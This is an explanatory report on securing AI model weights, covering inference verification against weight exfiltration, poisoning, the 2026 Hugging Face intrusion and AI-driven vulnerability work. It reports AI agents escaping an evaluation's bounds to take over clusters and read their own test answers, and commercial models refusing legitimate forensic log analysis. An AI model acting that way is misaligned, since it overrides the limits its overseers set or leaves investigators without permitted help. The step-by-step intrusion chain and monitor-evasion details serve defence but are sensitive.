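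They did not test an edit like PoisonGPT's, which would rarely affect an answer. The check could still find it, because "Yuri" in place of "Neil" should produce a large gap. If Tarn sends a million answers a day and the edit changes 100 of them, rechecking a random 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one changed answer on the first day, and a 99.9 per cent chance within a week.

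The same method can reveal theft. An intruder who controls a server can hide the model's weights in its answers by choosing between equally plausible words, with each choice encoding part of the file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replaying answers would slow the theft at least 200-fold for a model with 30 billion weights. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, by the paper's estimate, which gives the owner time to find the intruder.

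Turning these gaps into a usable alarm proved difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one harmless mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of complete answers, depending on the model. When they set an alarm to go off at the first token that Rinberg's method classed as dangerous, it flagged nearly every honest server and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

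Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine evidence from many answers instead. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer by 0.8. For an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The monitor raises an alarm at 200. The chance that an honest server ever reaches that score is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs, or 1 in 100 after allowing for errors in estimating q. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to estimate q.

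In simulations on four models, this monitor caught every intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties, which on one model escaped detection for 250 answers while leaking 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing Tarn's weights would take about 530 trillion tokens, or nearly a year and a half at a trillion tokens a day. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, so the method protects weights much better than small secrets.

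In its October 2026 roadmap update, Anthropic described a prototype for its live service that checks whether answers match the weights they should have come from. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic so that no machine along the way can alter an answer unnoticed. The signatures have caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. This shows that they can detect accidental damage, but not that they would detect tampering by an attacker, who might take over the signing server. Anthropic didn't report how much traffic the prototype checks or how many false alarms it raises.

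### Proofs for outsiders

Customers may want to know whether the company or a reseller substituted another model, but they cannot replay an answer themselves to check. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that they have neither the weights nor the random seed, and cannot see hidden instructions in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that cryptographically proves that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg adds in *Sable* (2026) that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. Solberg's own system covers a whole answer and takes 41 to 50 times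 as long as the inference, but about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits only open models.

Both systems also require a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. In Solberg's tests on one model, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86 per cent of the time. Song avoids the conversion by proving random samples of the original calculation, but at the default settings the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. That would expose a cheap substitute model, but it doesn't guarantee that a single false fact would be detected.

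### Sabotage before the signature

A signature shows that nobody has changed a model file since someone signed it, but the file may already have been harmful. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates this protection when it describes signing as confirmation that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

Suppose someone adds a few hundred documents to Tarn's training data that teach the model to write insecure code for a certain bank. Every check still passes, because the engineers sign their commits, the build system records its inputs correctly, and the training system signs the finished weights. Inference verification passes too, because the trusted machine uses the same poisoned weights and produces the same insecure code. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which cannot stop a model from revealing its own weights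 if that is its intended behaviour.

An authorized saboteur has the same advantage. The ByteDance intern who hid code in checkpoints had legitimate access to the cluster, so a system that signed whatever the intern saved would have given the altered checkpoints a valid signature. Two-party control makes this harder by requiring a second person's approval, but that person has to recognise the sabotage.

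Tarn therefore has to inspect the data and test the model's behaviour before signing, although neither check will find every problem. The development logs that Anthropic plans to have by January 2027 are also meant to reveal manipulation of training. If Tarn learns in June that a dataset was poisoned in March, it can use signed provenance records to identify which models to withdraw and which earlier version it can safely restore.

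## The 2026 intrusions and the credentials that software uses

At Tarn Labs, the invented developer, the systems that build, sign and serve the model log in to one another with nobody present. Tarn's MFA, however strict, doesn't cover these logins because it applies only to people. A program cannot touch a security key, so engineers usually store a service credential where the program can read it. An intruder who takes control of the program can read the credential too, and can often use it from anywhere.

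On 10 May 2026, an intruder got from one vulnerable program to the victim's internal database in less than an hour. The program was marimo, an open-source notebook in which researchers write and run Python, and the victim had left it open to the internet. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the intruder exploited a flaw in marimo, found two cloud credentials on the machine, and used them to fetch a private key from a cloud store of secrets. The requests came through 11 addresses, so blocking one would not have stopped the attack. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* attributes the intrusion to an AI agent and calls it the first of its kind that the security company Sysdig had recorded. The intruder attacked one installation and did not alter the marimo package that other people download.

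### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Two months later, intruders used service credentials on a much larger scale at Hugging Face. The intruders were AI agents, about 700 by one independent count, that belonged to OpenAI, which was evaluating their hacking skills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the company published a technical report on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the report's summary, which lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July,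 or about one every 11 seconds.

The agents got in through a program that processes uploaded datasets. Each dataset comes with a settings file that tells the program where to find the data, and the agents uploaded one that pointed to files on Hugging Face's machine. The program read those files and returned their contents, including its environment variables, which are settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Hugging Face had put passwords and cloud keys in those variables. The disclosure of 16 July described both entry flaws as ways to run code, but the later report shows that this one only revealed files.

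The other was an injection flaw. The program treated part of the settings file as a template and carried out any instructions in it, so the agents could run Python inside Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face checked these settings files against a list of approved web addresses. This check had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to make the program fetch cloud credentials over the network, but it did not cover local files or templates.

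From there the agents relied mostly on credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells credential management, divides the escalation into 12 steps and finds that the agents did not have to defeat an authentication control in any of them. However, trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) notes that some of those credentials carried far more privileges than their owners needed, which is a security flaw even if every login is valid.

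The agents first used the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a cloud company gives each rented machine temporary credentials. The dataset program did not need these credentials but could reach the address, so the agents could log in to the cluster as the machine itself. They then asked the cluster's control system for tokens belonging to a storage driver, a program that attaches disks, and it issued tokens valid for 24 hours. Hugging Face had allowed the storage driver to start programs anywhere in the cluster and had no rule against starting a program with full control of its machine. The agents started such a program at 19:53 on Saturday and went on to take over 11 machines.

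At 20:23 the agents began reading the cluster's stored secrets, and one entry held 136 keys. One key could add devices to Hugging Face's private network, and the agents used it to enrol 181 during the intrusion. Another belonged to an internal connector that linked the company's clusters. The company had used the same credential for many clusters and given it full administrative power in each, so at 22:43 the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. According to Delinea's timeline, they had read their first cluster token twelve and a half hours earlier.

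### What the agents reached, and how Hugging Face responded

The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggest a link to hacking tests. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to their own evaluation. The agents also read search records and an internal database, though network logs show no bulk copying from that database. The main production database accepted connections only from listed addresses, and two attempts to reach it timed out.

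A stolen credential for GitHub, where the company keeps its code, let the agents write to a few internal repositories. They proposed a change there, but a rule restricting what the build system may run blocked the harm this could have caused, and no altered software shipped. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or packages.

A malicious intruder with the same access might have done much more damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had marked every destructive cloud request as a trial run. The account of the damage comes mainly from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the company also disclosed several of its own embarrassing mistakes, which makes its account more credible. OpenAI has been working with the security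 company CrowdStrike to check what its models did in its own network and Hugging Face's.

In its first statement, Hugging Face credited its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, with recognising an attack by connecting several of them. But according to the later report, the system had failed to rate the alert as serious enough or call the staff on duty, so the company lost valuable time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that Hugging Face's defences had also blocked suspicious requests for days without anyone responding. Only 271 of the 17,600 actions, about 1.5 per cent, belonged to the phases in which the agents moved through internal systems, so a person reading the logs in order would have had to read through many failed or trivial actions to find them.

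Hugging Face closed both entry flaws, cut off the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. It wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution, and shut down the internal connector to redesign it. It also replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had not entered. Serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day.

### Credentials that last for minutes

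Replacing every credential after an intrusion is slow and can break working systems. Tarn can avoid much of that work by giving programs no permanent credentials in the first place. The usual method is workload identity, in which a program logs in by proving which program it is. Suppose Tarn has a program called the evaluator, which tests new models every night and saves the results in a cloud storage service:

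1. An administrator tells the storage service to trust tokens signed by Tarn's cluster, and to recognise the evaluator by name.
2. When the cluster starts the evaluator, it gives the program a signed token. The token contains the program's name, the service that may accept it and an expiry time.
3. The evaluator presents the token. The storage service checks the signature with the cluster's public key, then checks the other details.
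4. The storage service returns a credential that lets the evaluator write to one folder for 15 minutes.
5. Shortly before the credential expires, the evaluator repeats the exchange.

Mistral's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar arrangement for the French developer's customers. No one has to store a key in a settings file or remember to change it. A thief who copies a 15-minute credential at a random moment can use it for another seven and a half minutes on average, compared with six months for a key that Tarn changes once a year.

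Short lifetimes help less while the intruder is still inside the program, because the program can keep renewing its credential. The method also relies on the cluster to issue tokens only to the right programs. At Hugging Face, the agents requested the storage driver's tokens through the normal procedure. Naming the service that may accept a token prevents a thief from using it elsewhere, but as trackr.live explains, someone with permission to request new tokens can name a different service.

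Tarn therefore has to limit permissions as well. The evaluator needs to write results but not to delete models, and a storage driver should not be able to start programs across the whole cluster. The cluster can also block any program that requests full control of its machine from starting unless an administrator has approved an exception. Some of Hugging Face's permissions were narrow enough to stop some of the agents' actions before anyone had responded to the alerts. The cloud system denied every change the agents tried to make with the machine's credentials, and 84 operations against stored credentials and cluster keys also failed.

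Environment variables are a poor place for secrets because a program normally passes them to any other program it starts, and they often end up in error reports. Tarn could keep the secrets it still needs in a separate store that releases each one only to the program that uses it. Encrypting the store is sensible but would not have stopped the Hugging Face agents, because they had permission to read the secrets and the system decrypts a secret for anyone with that permission.

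The metadata service is easier to deal with. Few programs need the machine's own credentials, so Tarn can block all the others from reaching the service's address. Delinea considers this the most valuable single change in the chain, partly because it requires only a new configuration. Hugging Face has since made this change for all its workloads.

Some permanent secrets will remain, such as a password for an old database that supports nothing else. Automatic rotation replaces these on a schedule and updates the programs that use them. It mainly protects against the use of credentials that leaked some time ago. The OpenAI agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at other services, and regular rotation might have made those credentials useless before the agents found them.

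### Keys that make other credentials

The secrets the agents took included the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. The agents could use it to make valid tokens that no issuing system had a record of. Hugging Face saw the agents use these tokens only to read their own private datasets, but other services that trusted the key might also have accepted the tokens.

Tarn can keep such a key in a hardware module that signs on request, as it should for the key that signs its models. An intruder then cannot copy the key, but a compromised program with unlimited permission to request signatures could still get forged tokens signed. For this reason, trackr.live recommends putting a small service in front of the key to check each token's name, recipient and lifetime before the module signs it.

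Replacing a stolen signing key does not take effect everywhere at once, because many services keep a copy of the list of keys they trust. A forged token stops working at whichever comes first:

the token's expiry, or the service's next update of its list

Suppose a forged token lasts 24 hours and a service updates its list of keys every six hours. After Tarn removes the old key from the list, the service may accept the token for up to six more hours. Tarn should find out these intervals before an emergency, so it knows when an old key has stopped working.

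### Which links would have broken

| Step at Hugging Face | Measure | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passwords through the file flaw | No secrets in environment variables | The agents get source code but not the database password |
| Taking the machine's identity | Blocked metadata service | This route into the cluster closes |
| Taking over 11 machines | Narrow permissions for the storage driver | The agents have the driver's tokens but cannot start programs with them |
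| Reading 136 keys at once | Workload identity | Many of the keys never exist |
| Enrolling 181 devices | Short-lived, single-use keys | At most one device joins with each key |
| Controlling two clusters in a second | A separate, limited credential for each cluster | One stolen credential affects one cluster |
| Forging identity tokens | A restricted signing service | The agents cannot take the key away |

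*Estimates based on the accounts by Hugging Face, Delinea, Kaspersky and trackr.live.*

The table omits key rotation because it would probably have helped little here. The agents began reading the stored secrets at 20:23 and used the network key at 21:23, so even daily rotation would most likely have come too late. Tailscale, which makes the private-network software, argues in a post quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz that workload identity would have removed the need to store a reusable network key.

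Each estimate assumes that the agents would not have found another way in, and they tried a great many. Kaspersky suggests that an agent can test 500 lines of attack where a human hacker might test five. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a person trying five succeeds 4.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵), while an agent trying 500 succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time. If the chance for each attempt fell to 0.1 per cent, the agent would still succeed 39 per cent of the time. Attempts against one company are not really independent, but the effect of so many attempts is a reason for Tarn to fix several links, even if one repair would have stopped this particular attack. Tarn should not leave the 136 keys in one place just because attackers can no longer reach the metadata service.

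Unusual use of a valid credential can also reveal an intruder. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's cloud machines from servers at two outside hosting companies, and Hugging Face is now building tools to flag such use. Tarn could have its services reject these requests. An alarm on token requests is more useful if it sounds only when a machine requests a token for a program that it is not running. If 300 programs each renew a token hourly, the cluster receives at least 7,200 legitimate requests a day, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for each one. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating actions that have already succeeded, but recommends using these only as supporting evidence.

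### Publishing packages without a stored key

A stolen publishing credential can be worse than a stolen database password, because it lets the thief send harmful code to everyone who installs a package. In December 2024 intruders put cryptocurrency-mining software into several releases of Ultralytics, a widely used package for recognising objects in images. The project already published its releases through a form of workload identity, in which the Python package index issues a short-lived credential to a verified build system. The intruders made the first harmful releases by tampering with the build, and later ones by using an old publishing token that the project had not revoked.

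Hugging Face (2026) introduced the same publishing method for models in June, a month before its own intrusion. A company's build system can now upload a model without a stored token. If Tarn adopts this method, it also has to revoke its old tokens and still needs to protect the build, since a verified build system will publish whatever an intruder gets it to build.

### Commercial models and the attack logs

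Hugging Face had to work out what the agents' thousands of actions had done before it could tell which credentials they had taken. It planned to have language models read the logs, and started with two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. This required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked many of the requests. According to Forlini, the models refused a large part of the work.

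The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let the team do in hours what would normally take days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after working out the encoding. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

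Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. The advice is sensible for companies with enough computing power. Others could apply in advance to a scheme like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, though they would then have to share their logs with the provider. Whichever model a company uses, the model should not be able to change systems, because an attacker may have written part of the logs and could have included instructions to the model.

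### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Developers have reason to restrict the models that are best at hacking, but every outside company given access adds logins to protect. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because the model can carry out cyberattacks. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

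One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to gain access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

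By this description, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, which stayed on servers the group did not control. Anthropic could therefore close the account and, if the service kept logs, check what the group had asked. It could have done neither if the group had been running a stolen copy.

Phishing-resistant MFA would stop an outsider who had stolen the contractor's password, but not a contractor who logged in and let friends use the session. Workload identity would not help either, because the credentials belonged to a person. Anthropic could require contractors to work on managed devices, limit each person's access to the period of an evaluation, and monitor for use that does not fit the assigned work. Monitoring seems the most promising in a case like this, because people chatting with a model for their own purposes are unlikely to make the same pattern of requests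 as a professional evaluator.

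## AI that finds, writes and proves code

A model that can find software flaws for intruders can also find them for developers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to the model so that they can repair their software first. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

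Finding a flaw does not protect Tarn Labs until somebody repairs it and Tarn installs the repair.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

A reported flaw in a product usually receives a CVE number, a public identifier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with help from AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Many of these flaws had probably been there for years, so the surge doesn't mean that software suddenly got worse.

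Software makers are also fixing more flaws. Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*, reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642, almost five times its July 2025 total. In October, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

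VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4 per cent. If that share held in both years, attackers exploited roughly 670 flaws in 2025 and roughly 1,400 so far in 2026, about twice as many. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total of recorded flaws but not the number that attackers use. The 1.4 per cent figure is good evidence that attackers ignore most recorded flaws, but it is a poor measure of how fast the danger is growing.

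### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. These totals exclude flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find in their own products.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
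| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

*Source: Anthropic. Not every reported finding went through outside review.*

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went without an outside check to maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after open-source projects. If the firms did all their reviews in the seven months after Glasswing began, they would need almost three more years at the same pace to review the remaining 31,590 candidates.

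VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217. Only 15 of these were made since early September, a period in which Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the counts differ because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows of a released fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12 per cent of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and 4 per cent by VulnCheck's.

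One of VulnCheck's criticisms seems mistaken. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise shows that its models often report the same flaw more than once, which wastes reviewers' time.

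The criticism about false alarms is stronger. The security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, a figure that includes real bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. But by early November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, and VulnCheck notes that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may fare better. Even so, a maintainer has to spend time on every false report. Since October Anthropic has let projects ask for unreviewed findings, and it has sent out nearly 5,000, which moves the work of reviewing them to the maintainers.

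### Why repairs fall behind

A developer can run a thousand searches for flaws at once because none depends on the others. Repairs are harder to divide. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, find its cause, change the code without breaking anything that relies on it, and test and release the result. Then every user has to install it. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes from work with security teams that the bottleneck has moved to verification, triage (deciding what to handle first) and patching.

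If a model finds 40 real flaws a week in Tarn's code and the engineers repair 15, 650 are still open after half a year. If the model found 80 a week, 1,690 would be open. Tarn is still better off knowing about them, but the list is now worth stealing, and Tarn has to protect it as carefully as a credential. Anthropic's ledger shows only a hash of each finding until disclosure, so Anthropic can later prove what it knew without having revealed the flaw to attackers.

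Attackers exploit flaws faster than most are repaired. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from the security company Rapid7. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes recent attacks on OpenEMR, a medical records program. On 8 November, VulnCheck issued CVE numbers for a batch of OpenEMR flaws and set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 in 23 days.

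AI has also made it much easier to turn a published patch into an attack. Anthropic gave two models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that the next version of the browser had already fixed. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack on the engine twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Users who had not yet updated would have been at risk.

### Patching a cluster that cannot easily stop

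Some of the newly found flaws are in software that AI developers depend on. Anthropic's published list includes flaws in the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and runc, which starts isolated programs on many clusters. The runc flaw let a program image write to files on the host machine, outside its isolated area. Trail of Bits lists flaws in vLLM, the open-source inference server, along with proposed fixes. One of these flaws let a negative frame count switch off the limit on video frames.

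Suppose Tarn trains its next model for 100 days on 1,000 machines that exchange results after every step, so all of them have to wait if one restarts. Installing a kernel update means saving a checkpoint, updating, restarting and testing, which takes 90 minutes. Doing this weekly would take up 0.9 per cent of the training time, and doing it daily would take up 6.3 per cent.

The weekly cost is bearable, but updates bring another risk. A new chip driver might crash the run or slightly change its arithmetic, so engineers prefer to freeze the software until training ends. At this year's average of 316 a day, about 31,600 flaws would receive new CVE numbers during Tarn's freeze. If one in 200 affected the cluster, Tarn would have 158 to deal with, and at the 1.4 per cent rate attackers would exploit about two of them, though nobody can tell in advance which. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass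 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the machine and the harm to the business, not by severity score alone. Tarn would therefore fix a moderate flaw in the program that receives customers' requests before a severe one in a tool that only works offline.

The machines that serve customers are easier to update because they work in separate groups. Tarn can take one group in twenty out of service at a time, and if each takes half an hour, the whole update takes ten hours and needs 5 per cent spare capacity. For the training cluster, Tarn can test each update on a few spare machines and then install it at the next planned stop. Until then, it can block the network route that an attacker would need, though an intruder who is already inside may have another.

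### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, including code for systems that hold or serve model weights. Older tests of AI-written code found frequent vulnerabilities. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete programs in 89 situations where a well-known mistake was likely, and about 40 per cent of the 1,689 results were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45 per cent of the results. Both tests used tasks that invite mistakes, so the rate for ordinary code would be lower. Current models are also far more capable than those tested.

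In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested newer models on the harder job of repairing known vulnerabilities. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complex flaws from real software. Depending on the test, the models had one attempt, could try again after an automatic check, or could explore freely. The researchers also varied the prompts, including how complete and correct the information was. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did.

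Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Filtering semicolons out of the job names in Tarn's launcher would be an example.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix known flaws. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only six flaws, chosen for their difficulty, and sometimes used misleading prompts. Stronger models have appeared since. The result still matters for Glasswing's backlog, because developers cannot clear it safely just by having a model write thousands of patches.

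### Review when output multiplies

The number of flaws that reach users depends on more than the quality of each line:

flaws released = lines written × flaws per line × share that checks miss

Suppose Tarn's engineers used to write 6,000 lines of code a day with one flaw per 1,000 lines, and reviewers caught 60 per cent of the flaws. Tarn then released 2.4 flaws a day. Now AI writes 60,000 lines a day with half as many flaws per line. If the checks still catch 60 per cent, Tarn releases 12 flaws a day. To get back to 2.4, the checks would have to catch 92 per cent.

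People can't review all this code alone. At 400 lines an hour, carefully reviewing the old output took the whole team a combined 15 hours a day. The new output would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 people working full time. Companies that still require a person to approve every change, but don't hire those people, will get approvals from people who have barely read the code.

Tarn can automate the checks that don't require knowing what it intends the code to do, such as fuzzing every change, requiring a memory-safe language, and rejecting code that passes text to a shell, unpickles network messages or contains a credential. These checks take almost no effort per line, so they keep up with the model's output. Tarn should also hide some of its attack tests from the model that writes the code, and prevent that model from changing the rules its code has to pass.

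A second model can review what the first one wrote, as Claude does for routine changes at Anthropic. This lets human reviewers concentrate on code that controls permissions, such as the approval system for the model weights. The model's review adds little, however, if both models are copies of the same one and miss the same flaws.

### Proving that a function stays inside its memory

Formal verification replaces testing on examples with a mathematical proof about every possible input. Suppose Tarn's upload program, written in C, has a function that measures the title of an image. The title sits in a reserved area of n bytes at t, and a zero byte marks its end if it is shorter than the area:

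```c
int title_length(const char *t, int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n && t[i] != 0)
        i = i + 1;
    return i;
}
```

The bytes are t[0] to t[n−1], so the claim to prove is that 0 ≤ i < n whenever the function reads t[i]. The proof assumes that n is not negative and that the area has n bytes.

1. Before the loop starts, i is 0, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
2. Suppose 0 ≤ i ≤ n at the start of a pass. C checks the condition from left to right and stops if the first part is false, so the function reads t[i] only if i < n. That read is inside the area.
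3. If the loop continues, i was less than n, so i + 1 is at most n. The statement 0 ≤ i ≤ n is still true at the start of the next pass.

By induction, every read in every pass is inside the area. These three steps cover all 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible contents for n = 256, which are far too many to test.

If the programmer had written the two conditions in the other order, `t[i] != 0 && i < n`, the function would read t[i] before checking i, and step 2 would fail when i equals n. A title that fills the whole area would make the function read one byte past the end of the area. Shorter titles would never reveal the mistake, but anyone attempting the proof would find it.

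The proof depends on its assumptions. If another part of the program calls the function with n set to 300 when the area has only 256 bytes, the function will read outside the area, even though the proof is still correct. A proof about the whole program therefore has to cover every place that calls the function.

Engineers write such proofs in a language that a small program, the proof checker, can verify step by step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing them, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. A model's mistake then wastes computing time but doesn't make the software unsafe.

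### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proving code correct was too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a joint project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. Each library already had small test programs that pass it one input at a time. A fuzzer runs such a program on as many inputs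 as time allows, while Claude's proofs cover every input up to a set size.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a Linux machine with a RISC-V chip. Within those limits, they show that each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could give the same assurance.

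The guarantee does not cover functions that the test programs never call or programs that do several things at once. Most AI servers also use x86 or Arm chips, which run different compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 chip, so this gap may close. A missing permission check would also go undetected, because a program that sends the weights to the wrong person still finishes normally.

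This last limit makes Claude's result less impressive compared with seL4. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. Claude proved a weaker property for far more code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a proof 900 times as long as the seL4 proofs, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length at a billion lines. Nobody could read either amount, so trust in the result depends on the checker, the model of the machine and the exact statement of what Claude proved.

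People still have to state correctly what is to be proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a verification company, but the title example supports them, because even a perfect proof fails if the value of n is wrong.

Tarn would benefit most from proofs about the small programs that guard the weights. For example, it could try to prove that its storage system never releases a weights file without a current approval from a second person. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, research on AI that writes more secure code came fifth in importance and formal verification came ninth. Preventing unauthorized exfiltration was given as an example use of formal verification.

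### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

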